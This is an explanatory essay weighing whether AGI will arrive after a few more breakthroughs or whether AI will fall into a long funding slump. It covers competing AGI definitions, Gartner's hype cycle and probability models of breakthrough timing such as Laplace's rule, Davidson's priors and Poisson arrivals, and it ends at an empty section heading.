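# Will AGI come from a few more breakthroughs, or will AI fall into a long slump?

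## The two forecasts and what each one requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks. There are two competing forecasts about whether and when anyone will build it. One is that today's systems lack only a few advances and that researchers are closing the gaps quickly. The other is that AI is in a hype cycle, and that enthusiasm, which now far exceeds results, will collapse and be followed by a long period of disappointment, as happened to AI research in the 1970s and again around 1990. Each forecast combines several claims about technology and money, some of which could be true and others false.

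### What counts as AGI

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a very high standard for AGI. In a Davos interview published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". The system would have to come up with its own breakthrough conjecture, a theory of physics on the level of general relativity, or a new genre of art. Proving a known conjecture would not be enough. Hassabis also includes physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies.

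Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a scale instead. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that, so his forecast for AGI depends on which definition is used.

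OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, sets another standard for AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers may date the arrival of AGI to this model. OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had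 given no definition and no evidence. Because people use different standards, one person may announce that AGI is here and another may forecast that it is ten years away when both are describing the same machine.

### Models, compute and benchmarks

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text (a "token"). A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers compare the model's predictions with the actual next token, across trillions of tokens, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. This is how reasoning models learn to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. The parameters normally don't change after release. Hassabis said in Observer's *DeepMind's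 Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) that today's models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world". A model can search the web and use what it finds for the rest of a session, but the search doesn't change its parameters.

Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb for standard language models is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Those operations need chips, buildings and electricity, so forecasts about research also depend on financing.

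Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power (compute), data or parameters with largely unchanged methods. Prediction error falls roughly as a power of compute. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 percent, and lowering it by another 11 percent requires ten times more again. Steady gains from scaling alone therefore require multiplying the compute budget each time. No known rule links a given drop in prediction error to a particular new ability, so even a reliable scaling curve leaves open what the next model will be able to do.

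Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard test conditions and 99.9 percent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. A score therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not accept even the higher score as proof of AGI, because the benchmark's environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

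A breakthrough is a new method that makes possible what more computing power and tuning of existing methods would not have achieved in the same period. The standard example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper and that underlies nearly all current language models. The release of a new model is a commercial event and does not necessarily involve a breakthrough. The model may contain one, or a hundred small improvements, or mostly more compute, and its version number doesn't show which. People can reasonably disagree about whether a recent advance qualifies, because nobody can observe what the same years would have produced without the new method. Hassabis makes the distinction less clear when he tells Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation".

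### The first forecast: a few more breakthroughs

The strongest case that a few more breakthroughs will lead to AGI starts with what AI can already do. Language models write software, solve hard mathematics problems and operate computers, and their remaining failures mostly involve a few abilities that researchers can name. Hassabis thinks that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", such as continual learning (acquiring lasting new knowledge during use, without a new training run), better memory and better long-term planning. Researchers have earlier work to build on. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games from scratch, though Hassabis concedes that games are far easier than the real world and that the methods may not carry over. Existing methods also continue to yield improvements, and a laboratory can scale them up while looking for new ideas. If scaling turns out to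 be enough by itself, AGI will require no further breakthroughs, which would be even more favorable than the forecast assumes.

Three things have to be true for this forecast to come out right:

1. Few advances are missing.
2. They come soon.
3. Together they suffice.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A single missing advance could take thirty years, or five could all arrive within three. Every item on today's list could also arrive on time and leave a system that still falls short, for a reason nobody had listed. This last possibility is the hardest to rule out in advance, because one deficiency can hide another. As long as a system forgets each session when it ends, nobody can observe how well it would run a research project for a year. The probabilities of the conditions also multiply, so someone who gives the first a probability of 70 percent, and each of the others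 70 percent provided that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole forecast only 34 percent.

### The second forecast: a long slump

The hype cycle is a product of Gartner, an American research and advisory firm whose analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995. It is a curve that rises steeply, drops, and then climbs gently to a level stretch. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its hype cycle for AI, describes five phases:

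1. **Innovation Trigger.** A technical breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** The excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Early adopters see benefits, and others work out how to adapt the technology to their own organisations.
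5. **Plateau of Productivity.** More users see real benefits, and the technology becomes mainstream.

The strongest case for a slump is financial. AI companies have raised expectations of general intelligence, and they and their suppliers are building data centres on the assumption that the revenue will come. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) calculated that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12 percent return on invested capital. If AI providers keep spending at the current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be at risk of write-downs. Suppose that customers find the products disappointing and revenue falls short. Investors then withdraw, laboratories can't afford to multiply their compute again, models improve more slowly, and more investors leave as a result.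 This feedback could turn one bad year into an AI winter, a period of years in which funding for and interest in AI fall sharply.

A long slump in AI research, then, also has three conditions:

1. Results disappoint.
2. Money leaves.
3. Research depends on that money.

Again, each condition can fail while the others hold. Customers may complain while investors keep paying. Investors may leave while research continues, because profitable parent companies or governments step in, or because researchers find methods that need less compute. Gartner's curve directly supports only the first condition. Gartner says an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the entire cycle, although some technologies drop out along the way. On the curve, a recovery follows the trough, so a forecast of a ten-year slump needs an additional argument about money and research.

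### Expectations and capability

Gartner says the curve's "y-axis measures expectations," and the horizontal axis relates them to the innovation's proven value over time. Neither axis measures capability, meaning what a system can do, and this matters more for the dispute than the curve's shape. A firm might buy an AI system with a 20 percent error rate and expect the rate to fall to 2 percent within a year. If it falls only to 10 percent, the firm will be disappointed even though the system makes half as many mistakes.

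Different AI technologies also sit at different points on the curve. In January 2026 Gartner (2026) placed AI as a whole in the trough "throughout 2026". In September its Japanese branch published a curve for the Japanese market. ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう"幻滅期"* (2026) reports that this curve put the most advanced models ("frontier AI") and AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations. It showed retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers, already in the trough.

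Since capability and expectations can move separately, there are four combinations:

| | Expectations rise | Expectations fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability rises** | GPT-6 Astra beats its predecessor on a computer-use test, 72.6 to 65.7 percent, and OpenAI welcomes the public to "the AGI era". | Models improve through 2026, while Gartner places AI in the trough because businesses want proven returns first. |
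| **Capability stalls** | In the mid-1980s companies go on buying expert systems, programs of hand-written rules, although the method is nearing its limits. | Around 1990 buyers and funders abandon expert systems, and an AI winter follows. |

Both cells of the upper row describe 2026, which is possible because different people hold different expectations. A company that has just ended a failed pilot project and an investor in a frontier laboratory can look at the same models and revise their expectations in opposite directions.

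Disappointed customers and technology providers also control different budgets. Gartner's January press release, which put AI in the trough, forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.52 trillion for 2026, an increase of 44 percent. TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* reported that by September Gartner had raised the forecast to $2.7 trillion, an increase of 49.5 percent, with generative AI still in the trough. More than half of the January total, about $1.37 trillion, was for infrastructure, and Gartner attributed the growth there to technology providers building out their own foundations. The disappointed customers were not paying for most of the compute. These figures are forecasts by a firm that sells advice to the industry, but they show that low expectations and rising investment can coexist.

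Both forecasts can hold for a time. Businesses could spend two or three years cancelling pilot projects while a well-funded laboratory works out continual learning. The forecasts conflict only if the disappointment spreads to the people who fund the research and the research depends on their money. If the missing advances arrive before that money runs out, the downturn will have been a commercial setback on the way to AGI. If the money runs out first, the advances will come later, but no more of them will be needed than before. Both forecasts can also be wrong, if AI improves steadily for decades with neither AGI nor a collapse in funding.

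### Who holds which view

Hassabis and Legg most clearly hold the first forecast, and Hassabis has recently shortened his estimate to two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Observer reported in February that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also expect AGI within the decade, with Amodei expecting it sooner than Altman.

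Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but writes that "We won't see AGI this decade", so their disagreement is about the technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun considers language models a dead end on the road to AGI, which Hassabis explicitly rejects. Both critics deny that the present approach is only a few advances short of AGI, but agreeing with them doesn't require expecting investment in AI to fall. Gartner, whose vocabulary the second forecast borrows, projected in January that AI spending would rise again in 2027, to $3.3 trillion.

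## Probability models of how long the missing breakthroughs will take

Even if Hassabis is right that AGI needs only one or two more breakthroughs, its arrival date depends on how often breakthroughs come. Forecasters have built simple probability models to estimate the wait. Some forecasters use only the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI. Others estimate how many breakthroughs are missing and how often they arrive. The results range from a few years to more than a thousand, mostly because forecasters guess differently about quantities that nobody has measured.

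### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Forecasters use the same reasoning for AGI. They treat each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, and begin by assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each year without AGI makes the high values less plausible. After n such years, the average value of p, which is also the chance of AGI next year, is

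1 / (n + 2)

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives an easy way to remember this, which is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the share of successes.

For several years, multiply the chances of failure. The chance of failing next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of failing again the year after is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) as the chance of m more years of failure. The chance of AGI within m years is therefore

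m / (n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so n is 70 in 2026. That makes the chance of AGI next year 1/72, or 1.4 percent, and the chance within ten years 10/81, or about 12 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent at 71 years.

The rule works badly when n is small. It implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, by the forecasting researcher Tom Davidson, gives a plainer example. When the London office tower known as the Gherkin was finished in 2003, the rule would have put the chance of its collapsing within a year at 50 percent. In both cases, people had good reasons to expect otherwise that the rule leaves out.

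The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice, the length of a trial. With two-year trials the 91 percent becomes 83 percent, and with one-month trials it becomes 99 percent. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this dependence by treating time as continuous. If an event has happened S times in T years, they put the chance that it won't happen in the next t years at (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). AGI has happened zero times in 70 years, so the chance of getting it in the next ten is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5 percent. That is almost the same as Laplace's figure, because after 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters. Their formula keeps the optimistic starting point, however, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

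### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's fuller treatment is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that nobody has built AGI, and he asks what that person should expect. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

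The forecaster makes four choices:

- **Start time.** The year from which failures count, usually 1956.
- **First-trial probability.** The chance of success on the very first trial, which Laplace's rule fixes at 50 percent.
- **Virtual successes.** A number that sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. A higher number means a slower fall.
- **Trial definition.** A calendar year, or a given increase in research effort or in compute.

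If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v, the number of virtual successes, is 1. Suppose instead that N is 100, so the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/100, and that 100 years pass without AGI. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable and uses values of v between 0.5 and 1.

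The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson calls his arguments for it fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years, but this list leaves out the fields that failed. Mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance each year of settling a given notable open conjecture. He derives an upper limit of about 1/130 from how rarely inventions transform work and society. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

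With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1), where 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial. With N = 300 and one trial per year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2 percent, in 2020, after 64 failures. In 2026, after 70 failures, the chance for the remaining ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth, because someone who started at 1/300 didn't expect success that soon. The same record would lower the estimate much more for someone who had been sure AGI would come quickly. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would be extremely hard.

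Counting calendar years gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, even though far more AI research was done in 2020. Davidson instead counts each 1 percent increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as roughly 159 years of research in a typical field, and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40. The formula then gives 40/498, or 8 percent.

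He also tries trials based on the compute used to train the largest AI system to date. Compute has grown faster still, so the chance rises again:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All of these are probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial and gives 10 percent weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He puts the probability of AGI at 8 percent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and at 20 percent by 2100. He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent. That figure is more relevant today, because nobody had built AGI in his sense by the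 end of 2025.

The obvious objection is that the calculation takes the view of someone in isolation since 1956, so it deliberately excludes what people know language models can do. Davidson wrote in 2021 that his near-term figures were probably too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The excluded evidence could now raise or lower the estimate, since systems can do far more than they could then and people disagree about how much work remains before AGI. Davidson also says he chose the weights on the different kinds of trial by intuition.

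A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* also objected that the rule treats each year as an independent attempt, whereas success should become more likely as technology improves. Davidson had already tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In this version, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, that chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's figure, provided that both models gave AGI the same chance of arriving in the first hundred years.

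But the agreement depends on leaving open how many steps remain. Davidson assumes only that at least one is missing; there could be one or fifty. Hassabis and his critics disagree about that number, so Davidson's result can't settle their argument.

### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

To bring that number in, a forecaster needs two quantities: k, the number of breakthroughs still missing, and λ (lambda), the arrival rate, meaning the average number of breakthroughs per year. The simplest model is a Poisson process, in which events occur at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Over t years the expected number of breakthroughs is λt, and the probability of exactly i of them is e^(−λt) × (λt)^i / i!. AGI arrives with the k-th breakthrough, so the chance of AGI within t years is

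1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k − 1)]

where P(i) is the probability of exactly i breakthroughs in that time.

The rates in this example are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast. Suppose breakthroughs come once every three years on average. If two are missing, the chance of getting both within five years is 50 percent. If five are missing, the chance of getting them all in that time is 3 percent. At one breakthrough every six months, the chance exceeds 95 percent whether two or five are missing. Someone who believes in the faster rate can therefore be wrong about how many breakthroughs are missing and still be right to expect AGI soon.

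In practice nobody knows the rate either. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three possibilities: two breakthroughs a year, one every three years and one every ten years. Then three years pass without a breakthrough. The chance of such a drought is e^(−3λ), which is 0.2 percent at the fastest rate, 37 percent at the middle one and 74 percent at the slowest. Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting weight by the matching figure and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

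| Arrival rate | Weight before the drought | Weight after it | Two breakthroughs within five years | Five breakthroughs within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a year | 33% | 0.2% | 99.95% | 97% |
| One every three years | 33% | 33% | 50% | 3% |
| One every ten years | 33% | 67% | 9% | 0.02% |
| Weighted average before the drought | | | 53% | 33% |
| Weighted average after the drought | | | 23% | 1% |

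Almost all of the initial 33 percent chance of five breakthroughs came from the possibility that the fastest rate was correct. Three years without a breakthrough nearly eliminate that possibility, so the chance of five breakthroughs drops sharply. The chance of two also falls by more than half. If one breakthrough had arrived during those years, the middle rate would have had about 61 percent of the weight and the slowest 37 percent.

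Uncertainty about the rate also makes the range of plausible dates much wider. With two breakthroughs missing and a known rate of one every three years, the middle 80 percent of outcomes runs from 1.6 to 11.7 years. With equal weight on the three rates, it runs from about six months to more than 24 years. The median wait in that case starts at 4.4 years, but after three years without a breakthrough it rises to about 11 further years. A forecaster who still expects AGI in another four or five years at that point hasn't updated enough. Only someone certain of the rate could keep the same forecast, because in a Poisson process with a known rate, the time already waited doesn't change the expected time remaining.

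People who quote very different rates of breakthroughs may be counting different things. If AI researchers produce two breakthroughs a year but only one in six fills a gap on the way to AGI, the useful rate is one every three years. A run of impressive advances can therefore leave k, the number of breakthroughs still needed, unchanged.

The odds also depend on whether researchers work on the gaps in turn or all at once. The example above has a single stream of breakthroughs. Suppose instead that five teams each work on a different gap, and each succeeds at an average rate of one-third per year. The chance that all five succeed within five years is (1 − e^(−5/3))^5, or 35 percent, compared with 3 percent for the single stream. Large laboratories can fund parallel work, which supports the optimists' case, but only on gaps that somebody has already identified.

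### The Median Group's count of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group, tried to base such a forecast on history. Its researchers listed major technical insights behind AI, going back to Han-dynasty China, and built an interactive model based on the list. They used "insight" much like "breakthrough", to mean an advance in understanding that makes AI more capable without using more resources.

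According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the Median Group counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network design from the 1990s that helped neural networks retain information over long sequences. It fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945, which assumes a constant number of insights per year. Users of the model then estimate what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, as a single guess or a range.

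Nearly everything depends on that guess. If researchers have found I insights, that is a fraction f of the total, and they find r more each year, the remaining time is

I × (1 − f) / (f × r)

A simplified version makes the effect easy to see. Ignore everything before 1945, so that the insights found so far took 81 years. The remaining wait is then 81 × (1 − f)/f years:

| Fraction already found | Years remaining | Date of the last insight |
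|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2035 |
| 80% | 20 | 2046 |
| 50% | 81 | 2107 |
| 20% | 324 | 2350 |
| 10% | 729 | 2755 |

Two people could agree on every entry in the historical list and still disagree by seven centuries about how long the missing breakthroughs will take. The list shows how often breakthroughs have come, but not how many AGI will require in total.

Users who don't want to name a fraction can use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. The chance that the full list is more than x times as long as today's is then x^(−a), where a smaller a means a longer tail. If a is 1, the simplified version gives a chance of t/(81 + t) within t years, or 11 percent for the next ten years. This is the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's with a start in 1945. If a is 1/4, the chance is only 3 percent for the next ten years and 15 percent by 2100. So without a real opinion about the fraction,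 counting insights adds little to Laplace's rule, and the forecast depends mostly on the choice of tail.

Epoch AI lists the Median Group's own model as giving AGI a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 8 percent by 2050, and 15 percent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. When Epoch AI's staff divided their confidence among five forecasting models, they gave this one only 3 percent and Davidson's 28 percent. They gave half to Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates the compute needed for AGI by comparison with biology and has a median of 2052. Epoch AI suggests that the long tails in models like the Median Group's correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen, while models like Cotra's extrapolate the growth of inputs that people already understand. This is much the same disagreement as the one over k.

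### Can anyone count the missing breakthroughs?

Both the arrival model and the Median Group's model require a definite number of missing breakthroughs. Historians can count them reliably only in hindsight, when they can see which ideas mattered.

Continual learning might count as one breakthrough or four, depending on how finely someone divides it. The number of breakthroughs still needed, k, can also fall by one without a breakthrough if a larger model trained with existing methods acquires an ability that seemed to need a new idea, and it can rise if solving the memory problem exposes another weakness. The forecaster should therefore spread the probability over several values of k, which widens the range of dates again.

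Breakthroughs aren't independent either. One discovery often gives researchers the tools for the next, and a single wave of investment pays for work on many problems, so advances may come in bursts. If they do, three quiet years are weaker evidence of a slow average rate than the example suggested, and a crowded year is weaker evidence of a fast one. This should make both sides more cautious about inferring a trend from the latest year or two.

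### Harder ideas and more researchers

The assumption of a constant rate has drawn the most empirical work, though most of it concerns other industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the working paper's finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. They found a similar decline across a broad range of cases, and exponential growth continued only because research effort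 rose enough to offset it. A follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the blog Nintil, extends the finding beyond the United States.

Whether progress is getting "harder" depends on what counts as equal progress. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator notes that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and that the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density. The commentator finds it odd to expect that to take no more people than the first doubling did. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't reduce the effort the next doubling takes. A bigger problem for AI forecasts is that Bloom and colleagues measure steady percentage gains, and nobody has shown that breakthroughs become scarcer at the same pace.

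Davidson's researcher-year trials already allow for some of this. Each trial is a 1 percent increase in all the work done so far, so a field with a constant number of researchers gets fewer trials every year. After 50 years of steady effort, another year adds 2 percent to the total, and after 100 years it adds 1 percent.

The arrival model can show how much a changing rate would matter. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rate starts at one breakthrough every three years and that productivity in AI research falls as fast as it did in semiconductors. If the number of researchers stays constant, the arrival rate falls by 6.8 percent a year. If their number grows by 11 percent a year, as in Davidson's central case, the rate rises by about 3.5 percent a year.

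| Arrival rate | Two breakthroughs within 5 years | Five breakthroughs within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 6.8% a year | 41% | 29% |
| Stays constant | 50% | 79% |
| Rises 3.5% a year | 54% | 96% |

Over five years, drift in the rate of breakthroughs matters much less than the starting rate, which moved the five-year forecast from 9 percent to nearly 100 percent in the earlier example. Over twenty years, the drift can be decisive. Anyone who expects AGI after 2030 therefore needs to estimate whether ideas are getting harder to find, a question that matters little for earlier dates.

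A funding slump would also lower the arrival rate, since laboratories would have fewer researchers and less compute. If it halved the rate from one breakthrough every three years to one every six, the chance of two breakthroughs within five years would fall from 50 to 20 percent. Automating AI research could raise the rate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a history of forecasting, which covers later models, such as Davidson's, in which AGI arrives sooner because AI takes over part of AI research.

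## How often AI has had breakthroughs, and how much each one added

Major new methods in AI have come about once every two or three years since 2012, though companies release new models so often that breakthroughs can seem to happen every few months. Some of these methods improved AI far more than others. According to one set of experiments, most of the efficiency that language models gained between 2012 and 2023 came from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

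### Six methods since 2012

At least six methods have had a wide effect since 2012, meaning that they reached a mass product or that most leading laboratories adopted them:

| Method | First published | Wide effect | Lag | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | Recognising objects in ordinary photographs |
| Attention | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years | Translating long sentences, with every word of the original available at each step |
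| Transformer | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years | Processing whole passages in parallel, so that training can use far more compute |
| Large-scale pretraining | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years | One model that handles many tasks after a few examples |
| Learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years | Chatbots that follow instructions |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2025 | Under 1 year | Solving long problems in mathematics and programming |

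A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. The method spread only after a network called AlexNet, trained on graphics chips with a much larger set of labelled photographs, won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Learning from human feedback also took years to spread. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model towards the outputs people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the idea in 2017, and most people first encountered it in ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

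Some of the dates are debatable. Reasoning models seem to have spread to other laboratories within months if we count from OpenAI's o1, but the lag is about three years if we count from early 2022, when researchers showed that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps.

The six methods took effect over 13 years, an average of 2.6 years apart. A more generous list might add diffusion (the usual method for generating images), self-play in games, residual networks and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Even ten methods would be more than a year apart on average, whereas one breakthrough every four months would have produced about 40. A stricter list would have fewer than six methods. GPT-3, which made pretraining famous in 2020, had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but used nearly the same method, so its success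 came at least partly from scaling.

Newer candidates include multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to reduce the memory a model needs, and Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters during training. Beren Millidge mentions both in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). They make models cheaper to train or run, but so far neither has enabled models to do a new kind of task.

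Any list of AI breakthroughs is made with hindsight. The 2017 transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, and few people now remember most of the other AI papers from that year. If new methods typically take two to five years to have an effect, one that will matter in 2029 is probably already published or in use inside a laboratory. That is encouraging for anyone who expects AGI soon, but nobody can yet identify the method.

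### Model releases

New models take the lead much more often than new methods appear. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. Only one method in the table, reasoning models, took effect during those 28 months.

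Some of these lead changes were also tiny. GPT-5.3 Codex passed GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026 by about one point, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each model spanned more than nine points.

But a count of published methods may be too low for recent years. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design, training compute and training method, and other companies have become similarly secretive. Still, if companies were making large secret breakthroughs, their leads would probably last longer than seven weeks, unless rivals find the same things at about the same time or learn them from departing employees.

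### The spacing of new capabilities

Another way to estimate the pace is to count the broad abilities that AI has acquired. In March 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, debated such a count in the podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away*. Barnett argued, in what he called a vague argument, that AI acquired game playing in the late 2010s, language processing in the early 2020s and mathematical reasoning in the mid-2020s. If three or four such domains remain, he said, "we're maybe only 10 to 15 years away".

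Erdil disagreed for two reasons. First, he thought more abilities were probably missing. AI's economic impact was still small despite everything it had learned to do, and each success had exposed a weakness people had overlooked. Someone in 2010 could also have said that only one or two things were left. Second, training compute had grown about a billionfold while AI mastered those three domains, and nobody can repeat that growth quickly. Barnett conceded that this was "a very good point".

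Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, put numbers on the second objection in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Big new capabilities had arrived about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in compute. He estimated that the world could afford perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. The two ways of counting lead to very different forecasts:

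| Capabilities still missing in 2025 | If one arrives every three years | If each takes a thousandfold more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 2031 | 1 million times |
| 4 | 2037 | 1 trillion times |
| 8 | 2049 | 10²⁴ times |

Only the first row is clearly feasible by Besiroglu's estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would increase roughly 3,000-fold by 2030, enough for one more major capability. Erdil also expected one before the end of the decade, but guessed it would be something other than agency, the ability to carry out plans and adapt them when circumstances change.

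Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If capabilities arrive at random, three in ten years are compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one every 16 months to one every 12 years. Counting chess, Go and StarCraft as separate domains would give a higher rate.

The link between capabilities and compute is also uncertain. Patel replied that teaching a language model to chat or to reason had taken only a small fraction of its total training compute, and that agency might take a similarly small share. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because a laboratory in 2015 would first have needed trillions of tokens of data, tens of thousands of chips and a capable model to build on.

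Erdil said he would change his mind if models improved rapidly at tasks like playing video games for which they have no walkthrough. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against his view that agency would lag for a long time, although those games are a limited version of his test.

### What single changes contributed

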